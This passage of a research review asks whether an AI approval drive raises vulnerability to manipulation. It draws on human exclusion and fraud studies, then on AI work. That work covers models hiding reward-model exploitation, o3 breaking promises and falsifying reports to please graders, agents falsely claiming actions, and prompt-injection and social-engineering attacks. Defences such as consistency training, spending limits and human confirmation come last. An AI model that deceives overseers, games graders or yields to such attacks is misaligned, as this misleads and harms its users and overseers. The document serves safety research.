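These experiments are the closest evidence from human studies that a stronger wish for approval makes someone easier to influence. But Crowne's column gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and he was judging his own theory. He also came to think that the scale measured more than a wish for approval, because high scorers turned out to be defending fragile self-esteem. Some of them may have conformed to avoid looking foolish, without caring much whether the group liked them.

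### What exclusion does to people

Social psychologists long focused on motives such as self-esteem and paid less attention to the wish for acceptance, according to *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* (Leary and Gabriel, 2022). That changed after *The Need to Belong* (Baumeister and Leary, 1995) proposed that people have a basic need for a few lasting relationships. Meeting this need takes frequent, pleasant contact with the same people and a stable bond in which they care about each other's welfare.

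Baumeister and Leary expected people to differ in how strongly they need to belong, and expected the need to weaken once someone has enough relationships. They also expected a new friend to eventually make up for a lost one. People may want approval partly because they can't form a bond without it.

If this is right, someone who has just lost company should look for it elsewhere. Maner, DeWall and colleagues found this reaction in six experiments, reported in *Does Social Exclusion Motivate Interpersonal Reconnection?* People who faced exclusion showed more interest in making friends, formed better impressions of strangers and gave larger rewards to new partners. An attacker might therefore benefit from exclusion that somebody else caused.

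Carter-Sowell, Chen and Williams (2008) tested whether exclusion also makes people more likely to grant a request. Their study appears in *Kip Williams's List of Cyberball Publications*, which covers research using an online ball game in which the other players can stop throwing to the participant. Someone asked 65 students for a donation after they had played. The excluded students complied more than the included ones. It made no difference whether the request came alone, after a smaller one or after a larger one. But with only about 11 students in each of the six groups, the study could easily have missed such a difference.

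Exclusion doesn't always make people more obliging. *Social exclusion decreases prosocial behavior* (2007) found that excluded people were less helpful, and a 2015 study by Byrne and colleagues, included in Williams's list, found that they relied less on poor advice. The Byrne result could be consistent with the donations if exclusion makes people more eager to please but less trusting. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, normative influence would rise and informational influence would fall.

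The result on helping is harder to reconcile with the donations, unless people's behavior depends on whether they see a chance of being accepted again. Williams told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that excluded people go to great lengths to belong, but that those with little hope of it may turn to provocation or aggression. After long exclusion, they tend to become less helpful to people in general. So an attacker who isolated someone for too long might make them hostile instead of compliant.

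### Loneliness, agreeableness and fraud

Fraud resembles an attack on a model more closely than a charity appeal does, because the fraudster wants something the victim ought to refuse. In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 823 Americans aged 60 or over whose addresses US postal inspectors had linked to payments for mail scams. The researchers measured participants' loneliness on a scale from 1 to 3 and asked how often five types of fraud had happened to them in the past year.

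Each extra point of loneliness was associated with 46% more incidents (95% confidence interval 28% to 67%). One point is a large difference on this scale. A difference of one standard deviation corresponds to an increase of about 26%, roughly the same as for risky habits such as entering sweepstakes.

Seeing friends and family more often made no clear difference, and neither did living with someone or asking trusted people about money. But the analysis compared people who were equally lonely, so it would miss any protection that company gives by making people less lonely.

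The survey also can't show that loneliness leads to being defrauded, because losing money to a fraudster could make someone withdraw from other people. It had no comparison group from outside the inspectors' lists. About half the respondents reported a prize scam, and only 12% reported one in which someone posed as a partner, friend or relative. DeLiema and colleagues combined all five types of scam, so it's unclear whether loneliness matters more when the fraudster offers company.

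In *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017) compared 51 older Canadians who had fallen for a fraud with 100 who hadn't, and expected the victims to be more agreeable, meaning more inclined to cooperate. The table shows the gap between the two groups in standard deviations (d).

| Trait | Gap (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
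| Agreeableness | 0.24 | No |
| Trust in six groups of people | 0.16 | No |
| Honesty and humility | 0.39 | Yes, lower in victims |
| Self-rated memory, attention and language | 0.65 | Yes, lower in victims |

A study of this size would detect a gap of 0.5 about four times in five, but it would usually miss one of 0.24. The result therefore counts against a strong link between agreeableness and fraud but doesn't rule out a weak one. Agreeableness also differs from wanting approval, since an easy-going person may cooperate without caring what anyone thinks.

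Other personality traits have given inconsistent results too. The victims in the Canadian study were less conscientious than the non-victims. But *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, describes an argument that conscientious people are more exposed to phishing because they check their email diligently. It also cites research that found no correlation.

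### How far the comparison with people goes

All of these studies compare people who want approval more with people who want it less. None includes people who only act as if they want approval, so the studies can't show whether having a drive for approval makes a system easier to manipulate than imitating one does. At most, they suggest that a model with an approval drive would become somewhat easier to influence if the drive grew stronger.

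Even that inference is uncertain, because exclusion probably harms people more than it would harm a model. Baumeister and Leary argue that the need to belong evolved because groups could share food, look after children and watch for predators. In their account, an unmet need harms a person's health or adjustment, while an unmet want causes only passing distress. *Ostracism* (Williams, 2007) describes exclusion as a threat that people detect by reflex.

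A language model has no body to feed or protect, so it could have a goal of being accepted without anything like this alarm.

### A model that exploits its reward model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying models they have trained to pursue a chosen aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of its reward model. The biases were fictional, so nobody could recognise them from general knowledge.

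Marks and colleagues gave the model the objective by fine-tuning it on documents about what reward models prefer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on their grader experiments, that models trained this way went on to act on those preferences. For example, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) describe in *Split Personality Training* an open copy of the model that adds the populations of countries in brackets, even when they are irrelevant, because it has learned that its reward model prefers them.

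A habit is usually tied to the behaviour that training rewarded, so a model that acts on a preference it has only read about is probably driven by something more general. For example, a model might learn through training that raters like compliments, then read that they also like population figures and start adding those too. One possible explanation is that it has a goal of giving raters whatever they like. An attacker could exploit such a goal by convincing the model that raters like something the attacker wants.

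Imitation could also explain the connection, because a model trained on documents about AI systems that chase high scores may simply act like those systems. For their own experiments, Højmark and colleagues therefore wrote documents that described what a grader rewards but not how any model responds.

Auditors couldn't learn about the objective just by asking, because training had also taught the model to deny exploiting the biases. The open copy admitted this in 0% of cases. Marks and colleagues used methods that take the model out of its usual role. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, in which the model writes the user's next message or continues plain text with no chat format. Both can bring out information that the model hides when it replies as an assistant.

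Dietz and colleagues trained a second "honest persona" that reviews the model's replies using its internal states. It flagged 96.6% of the replies that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama model given only the text flagged 46.1% of the exploits. The honest persona also often named the fictional bias involved, although none of the biases appeared in its training.

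So the model had kept its beliefs about the reward model and could connect them to particular replies. That is more than a simple habit requires. But the fine-tuning had put those beliefs there, and a model that can name a reason for a reply may still have written it for another reason. (The 96.6% is also the best result from several versions of the review instructions, which probably makes it slightly too high.)

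### What training on a score produces

Training a model on a score can leave it with only a narrow habit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case in which Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored very well, and the model began steering every text towards one. A model with a drive for high scores should stop writing about weddings once it learns that the reward model now scores them poorly, whereas a model with only the habit would continue.

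Højmark and colleagues' promise test on early and late versions of o3 involved this kind of change in belief. The table shows how often each version broke its promise not to use a tool it needed. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
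|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A wish to satisfy the grader could therefore make this model keep a promise as well as break one. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

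Behavior learned through this kind of training can persist even when the prompt prohibits it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that had learned to exploit the grader on coding tasks did so 49.8% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 53.6% of the time with a prompt that explicitly prohibited it. If the model had only been playing the character in its instructions, the prohibition should have lowered the rate. The result is consistent with either a strong habit or a goal.

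Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore helped guide what the model did. Similar evidence about users would support an approval drive, but this finding concerns only graders.

### Transcripts compared with reinforcement

Results in the Højmark paper cast doubt on the expectation that a model that learned from transcripts would respond only to familiar cues, while one that learned through reinforcement would pursue approval more generally.

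To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a particular party, such as the grader. They first instructed the model to act for that party and kept the transcripts in which it succeeded. Then they removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the party looked like its own aim, and trained a copy on the rewritten transcripts. Redwood Research supplied another copy that had learned to cheat on coding tests through reinforcement learning.

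The researchers then measured each copy's grader gap, as they had for o3. The table shows the gaps when the grader and users preferred opposite ways of building lists in Python code.

| Copy of gpt-oss-120b | Grader gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29 |
| Trained on transcripts of pleasing the grader | 81 |
| Trained by reinforcement, and cheats on tests | 83 |

The copy trained on transcripts responded to an unfamiliar preference almost as strongly as the one trained by reinforcement, so the transcripts must have taught it something more general than a list of favours. But these figures come from one coding style and one set of short tasks, and nobody had matched the two copies beforehand. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the transcripts taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

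The copy that was meant to please users sided with them on the short tasks, but on three other coding tests it leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and this copy had learned its role least thoroughly. A drive for users' approval may therefore be harder to train into such a model than a drive for a grader's, at least in coding.

Models that behave similarly can also differ in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, emotional bonding and deference to users, into copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies learned from example conversations and others from documents describing the behaviour. Both methods worked, but the copies trained on documents confessed more readily. Tools that read or alter a model's internal states raised an AI investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of document-trained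 copies, but hardly helped with comparable copies trained on conversations.

### An experiment with matched models

Nobody appears to have trained two models to respond equally to familiar signs of approval and then compared them on unfamiliar ones. Researchers could do this with an open model and a rule that is harmless to break. For example, a crossword club's assistant could be told not to give out the day's solution before six in the evening, when members will sometimes want it sooner.

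1. Start with three copies of a model that has had as little training on human ratings as possible, and leave one unchanged.
2. Train the second on transcripts of an assistant that bends small rules for people who show approval.
3. Train the third by reinforcement, with a reward that depends only on how pleased a simulated user is.
4. Use the same situations for both, without mentioning the crossword club. Adjust the training until both copies break the club's rule equally often in response to familiar cues, such as praise and thanks.

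The two copies have to match on each cue separately, because two models with the same average can have different weaknesses. When the copies' rates are near 50%, measuring the difference between them to within 3 percentage points takes about 2,100 conversations per copy for each cue.

The training also has to be equally varied. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested models on two decision-making tasks. Models trained on demonstrations did badly with new instructions when the training instructions were always worded the same way, and much better when the wording varied. A copy trained on transcripts could therefore fail on new signs of approval just because its transcripts were repetitive.

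The researchers would then adapt three of the five tests for a drive to the crossword club:

- **An unfamiliar sign.** Each copy learns from documents that a green mark in the club's log means a member is pleased. The log shows that early solutions have earned green marks. For comparison, other versions of each copy learn that blue marks mean this and green marks mean nothing.
- **Withheld approval.** Before a member asks for the solution, the copy deals with a series of indifferent members or a series of grateful ones.
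- **Personal cost.** The copy has a limited number of steps in which to finish tomorrow's puzzle, a task it has also learned to do well. Each early solution uses some of them up, and the researchers vary both this cost and the approval on offer.

The predictions depend on what each kind of training has produced.

| Test | Only the reinforced copy has a drive | Neither copy has a drive | Both copies have a drive |
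|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar sign | Only the reinforced copy gives more early solutions when green means approval. | The meaning of the mark has little effect on either. | Both give more. |
| Withheld approval | Indifference makes the reinforced copy more obliging and the other one cooler. | Both follow the tone of the conversation or wait for a familiar cue. | Indifference makes both more obliging. |
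| Personal cost | Only the reinforced copy gives up more steps when more approval is on offer. | The steps given up depend on wording or habit. | Both give up more. |

The first test comes down to one number:

difference = (reinforced copy's rate with the sign − its rate without) − (transcript copy's rate with the sign − its rate without)

For example, if early solutions rose from 10% to 35% in the reinforced copy and from 10% to 12% in the other, the difference between the increases would be 25 − 2 = 23 percentage points. A difference near zero could mean that both copies responded strongly or that neither did. The separate rates would show which, and the unchanged copy would show how much of any response existed before the extra training.

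The result with gpt-oss-120b makes it more likely that both copies would respond to the green mark. But a model gives up nothing by changing its coding style, and none of the copies in that comparison had to go without approval. The promise test with o3 did involve a conflict between honesty and finishing the task, but it again concerned what a grader wanted.

The reinforced copy might also learn to please the grader behind the simulated user instead of the user. The researchers could test this by adding documents in which members and the grader have opposite preferences. The difference matters for security because anyone can pose as a pleased member, but an outsider would have more trouble convincing a model that its grader's preferences had changed.

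The test of withheld approval needs both short and long periods of indifference, because people who have been excluded for a long time may stop trying to please anyone. A model with a drive might do the same, so doing fewer favours after a long period wouldn't rule out a drive. The researchers could also have a different member thank the assistant warmly just before the request. If approval from one person can replace approval from another, as Baumeister and Leary expect of relationships, the thanks should make a model with a drive less eager to please the next member. An imitating model would probably continue in the warm tone and become more obliging.

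Researchers would need to repeat each kind of training several times, because even thousands of conversations with one trained model show only how that model behaves. The evidence that o3 became more responsive to its grader comes from a single training run, and Dietz and colleagues trained each version of their honest persona only once.

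## Which defences work, and would they still work against a drive?

Researchers have tested several defences against social engineering, but only on models that may have no approval drive. A defence that stops a model from responding to familiar cues could fail if the model has such a drive and seeks approval through other cues.

### Training a model to ignore the cue

If a model refuses a plain request but grants the same request inside a role-play, it already knows how it should respond. Consistency training uses the good reply as a lesson. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions. The simpler one works on the model's replies:

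1. Give the model a plain prompt that it handles well, and record its reply.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as a role-play or a remark that the user prefers a wrong answer.
3. Train the model to give the recorded reply to the altered prompt.

The second version works on internal states. It looks at the closing words that the two prompts share, and training reduces the average of

|state with the cue − original state without it|²

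The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers trained separate copies against jailbreaks and sycophancy, so they didn't show that one round of training can fix both.

| Measure | Before | Matching replies | Matching internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm test | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
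| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered, WildJailbreak test | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
| Sycophancy avoided when the user suggests a wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Matching replies prevented most jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in one test. That test had only 105 requests, all chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, also refused a smaller share of harmless requests. Its jailbreak rate on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless requests to the training data would help, but they didn't try it.

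Sycophancy fell less on Gemini, which had less room to improve. On Gemma 3 27B, matching replies raised the share of sycophancy avoided from 67.8% to 79.5%. The user's suggestion was always wrong in this test, so a model could also do well by always rejecting it.

Consistency training probably wouldn't remove an approval drive. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same reply with and without the cue, its internal states in the two cases moved further apart, so the model was still processing the cue. Training it to match its internal states instead avoids this problem, but prevented far fewer jailbreaks than matching replies did.

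A drive could also affect the reply to the plain prompt. If an assistant softens its criticism of everyone's work because it wants to be liked, its softened review would become the training target, and it would learn to give the same review when a user fishes for praise. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make a model consistently unsafe, so they trained only on cases where the original reply was good.

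### Rewarding attention to evidence

A model that ignored everything a user said would resist flattery, but it would also ignore good corrections. Mohsin and colleagues try to prevent this by formally defining resistance to pressure and attention to evidence, and rewarding each separately.

They first fine-tune a model on replies written without pressure. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes four replies to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward is a weighted sum:

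reward = resistance to pressure + use of evidence + siding with evidence against the user − empty agreement + factual correctness

A separate program calculates most of these scores by estimating whether one text supports or contradicts another. The last term applies only to maths and physics.

In the museum example, suppose the user insists that the museum is open on Mondays. If the notice says it is closed, the model gets the highest reward for saying "closed", which is what it would have said without the pressure. If the notice says the museum is open every day, the reply used for comparison changes too, and "open" gets the highest reward, so the model isn't rewarded for resisting the user regardless of the evidence.

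This training used claims of authority, but the resistance carried over to a separate test in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Sycophancy on that test fell by about 16 or 17 percentage points on each of five models. The resistance was still far from complete, since Llama 3.1 8B gave sycophantic answers 55.0% of the time, down from 71.5%.

Mohsin and colleagues report that fine-tuning alone made models less responsive to evidence and that reinforcement learning reversed this. The extent of the reversal is hard to judge because the paper gives conflicting definitions of its responsiveness measures.

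The penalty for agreement could also cause problems because it applies even when the evidence supports the user. Before training, Llama 3.1 gave slightly more positive feedback on work that the user claimed as their own than on other work. After training, this gap reversed to −1.8 points. With 200 test questions, the reversal could be due to chance, but a heavier penalty might teach a model to contradict people by default.

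The method was least effective in the cases where an approval drive would probably matter most. When users were emotionally invested in an opinion, the trained model shifted its position about as much as the original did. Training also failed to reduce moral sycophancy or the model's tendency to accept a question's mistaken framing.

Reinforcement learning might redirect a drive for approval from users to the grader without weakening it. A model that wanted approval could learn that disagreeing with users earns approval from whatever scores its replies. It would then resist flattery in tests, but it could still give in to a flatterer who convinced it that the grader wanted the same answer. Late versions of OpenAI's o3 were already very sensitive to what they believed a grader wanted.

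### Does it help to recognise an attack?

Reasoning models sometimes remark on manipulation in their reasoning. They did so with flattery in the study by Meincke and colleagues, but persuasion still raised their compliance overall.

People become less susceptible to persuasion tactics as they become aware of them, and the researchers expect something similar in models. This is hard to test because models probably detect clumsy messages more often, and clumsy messages may work less well even when undetected. No published experiment seems to have separated the effect of detection from the effect of clumsiness. Researchers could do so by keeping the message the same, inserting or deleting a remark about manipulation in the model's reasoning, and then letting the model continue.

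*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers gave AI agents access to simulated apps for payments, messages and passwords. An attacking language model posed as someone with a reason to ask for money or private information. In one version, its messages also contained direct commands to ignore the agent's safety rules, a technique called prompt injection. The table shows some results from the 160 Chinese-language tasks. If an agent never identified the attack, the researchers recorded the maximum number of turns.

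| Agent and condition | Average turn at which it identified the attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety instruction | 40.0 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 facing injected commands | 37.7 | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2 | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 facing injected commands | 36.0 | 15.6% |

The safety instruction nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4, although the agent didn't identify them any sooner, so a model can resist an attack without announcing that it has spotted a trick. Injected commands led both agents to identify attacks slightly sooner, but GPT-5.4 gave in far more often and Claude less often. Recognising an attack therefore doesn't guarantee resisting it, but these averages don't isolate the effect of recognition, because the injected commands were also an extra form of attack.

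A model can also reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examines 500 cases in which models reasoned in writing and then followed a misleading nudge from an authority or a majority. The reasoning was correct in 34.8% of the factual cases and 16.0% of the moral ones. In most of the others, the nudge had already distorted the reasoning. Islam and colleagues had found that correct reasoning was rarely followed by a wrong answer on their questions about images. We would expect this mismatch from a drive to please, but a habit of deferring at the last step would look the same.

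Longer reasoning helps most when the model can check the user's claim. Yang and colleagues found that, on hard puzzles, two models adopted the user's wrong answer in 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations without reasoning, and in none with maximum reasoning. The researchers also advise users to ask a question without attaching a preferred answer.

This defence gives a model less reason to rely on the user's word, but it doesn't remove any desire to please the user. A model with an approval drive could use the extra reasoning to work out what the user wanted to hear, especially on questions of taste or personal choice, where there is no correct answer to check against.

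### Telling a model to be careful

Developers can add a safety instruction without retraining the model, but the benefit varies. In He and colleagues' tests, the instruction lowered the success rate of attacks on GLM-5, an open model, from 61.8% to 36.9%, a much smaller proportional drop than for GPT-5.4. It was also less reliable when the attacker added injected commands, with 45.0% of those attacks on GPT-5.4 and 50.0% on GLM-5 still succeeding.

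GLM-5 also made more false claims about its own actions with the safety instruction (221, up from 187), such as saying it had called the police when it hadn't. He et al. conclude that safety instructions encourage a model to talk about safety instead of acting on it. But this isn't true of every model, since GPT-5.4's false claims fell from 64 to 52.

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they rewarded it for checking claims and penalised it for dangerous actions. The attack success rate fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the number of false claims fell from 120 to 37. Their attack tests can't show how often any of these defences would make an agent refuse its owner's legitimate requests.

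Huang and colleagues also found that asking for an independent judgement made models less sycophantic. But *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* found that, on moral questions, simple prompting changed how often models followed a nudge, not whether they distinguished good nudges from bad ones.

An instruction works well on a model that is imitating a character, because it changes the character. But a drive could persist under the new character and show up in other behaviour. For example, an agent told to be suspicious of strangers might report invented threats to try to impress its owner.

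### A more disagreeable character

Developers could instead try to give a model a character that doesn't mind annoying people. Training on Cheung and Yang's data with disagreeable users lowered jailbreak rates on all four models they tested, though only slightly on two. The models could have learned a style of refusing without any change in their motivations.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes a deeper change for his hypothetical brain-like AI, which is not a language model. He would like it to be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that studies how to protect the world from dangerous AI. It could read every book and website but would tell people what it finds instead of acting on its own.

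Byrnes prefers this character partly because he thinks the more obvious ones lead to sycophancy or worse. An AI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. An AI that took pride in being helpful could still be sycophantic, because most people don't consider it helpful to keep challenging someone who is mistaken.

The character would depend on pride in explaining things honestly, and Byrnes thinks that pride could grow out of a dislike of confusion. Then the AI's honesty wouldn't depend on whether a listener was pleased.

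He leaves much of the plan unsolved:

- He can't yet say how to reproduce this pride, because he is unsure how it develops in people.
- Developers would need to identify the AI's concepts of human emotions and connect them to its rewards. He has several ideas for this but no settled method.
- If the AI cared too little about the future, it would neglect important problems. If it cared too much, it might escape and try to solve them itself.
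- People might not believe its warnings, and it might be wrong. Byrnes points out that disagreeable nerds often disagree with one another.

He calls this his favourite plan but expects it to fail, since the alternatives seem even worse to him.

If this defence worked, the AI would have a motive to resist flattery, including kinds that its developers hadn't tested. Attackers would then have more to gain from misleading arguments and false evidence. They could also exploit the AI's urge to explain, for example by deliberately misstating a confidential fact and waiting for the AI to correct it.

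### Less approval, or approval from fewer people

Another approach is to weaken the drive for approval or limit it to certain people's approval. In the simple model of giving in, weakening the drive makes every offer of approval less tempting, while limiting it makes only outsiders' offers less tempting.

Weakening the drive for approval also protects against impostors, because the system doesn't have to recognise anyone. But it also makes the owner's disapproval matter less, which weakens one of the system's reasons to refuse an attacker. A selective drive preserves that reason but leaves the system open to impostors.

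Byrnes would keep some of the wish for approval. He thinks caring about real people's opinions can encourage respect for democratic fairness as well as sycophancy, and developers would have to balance the two. He would leave out the human pleasure in provoking enemies, possibly by fixing the AI's internal friend-or-enemy setting so that it treats everyone as a friend. He is less sure that this is safe, because the AI may need some capacity for spite to understand other people's feelings.

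Weakening the drive seems safer for an agent that deals with many strangers, because the agents in *Agents of Chaos* were poor at checking identities. But nobody has shown how to adjust such a drive in a language model. Developers can more easily decide whose instructions count by having other software verify the owner's account before an agent acts.

### Limits that hold even if the model gives in

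An agent can't send money that it has no access to, however much it wants to please someone. If p is the chance that an attacker persuades the agent on a given day, and L is the most it could then lose under its permissions, then

expected daily loss ≤ p × L

Training and instructions lower the chance that an agent gives in (p), while restricting its permissions lowers the loss if it does (L). For example, an agent that gives in 5% of the time and can spend £10,000 a day has an expected loss of up to £500. An agent that always gives in but can spend only £100 a day can't lose more than £100. An approval drive might raise p to 1, but it wouldn't change L.

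The limits have to fit the attack. In the study by He and colleagues, attackers often began with small requests, such as $50 for parking, and worked up to larger ones, such as a $3,000 deposit for surgery. A limit on each payment would stop the deposit but not a long series of parking fees, so the agent also needs a daily limit. Spending limits don't protect private information. One message can reveal a password, so an agent should have access only to the passwords it needs.

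A second safeguard is to require a person's confirmation before any action that would be costly or hard to undo. The agent shouldn't decide when to ask, because in He and colleagues' tests no agent checked even a third of the claims it could have verified. The request should show the amount and recipient taken directly from the payment system, because agents often misreported their own actions, and one that wanted approval would have a further reason to make a bad payment sound sensible.

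Confirmation has to come through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. In He and colleagues' hardest tasks, accomplices took over the channels that the agent would use to check a story. Checking with a second agent may not help. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues describe two agents that made each other more confident that they had foiled an impostor, although both relied on the same possibly stolen account.

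Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a model can break a promise, as the late version of o3 often did with its restricted tool. If the tool had been locked, the model's motives wouldn't have mattered. The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own permissions, since Ash let an impostor reassign administrative access.

Strict limits on an agent's tools make it less useful, and people who have to confirm every small action may stop reading what they approve. These limits also don't help in ordinary conversation, where a model can endorse a false belief or explain how to make a drug without using any tools. Preventing that still depends mainly on how the model responds.
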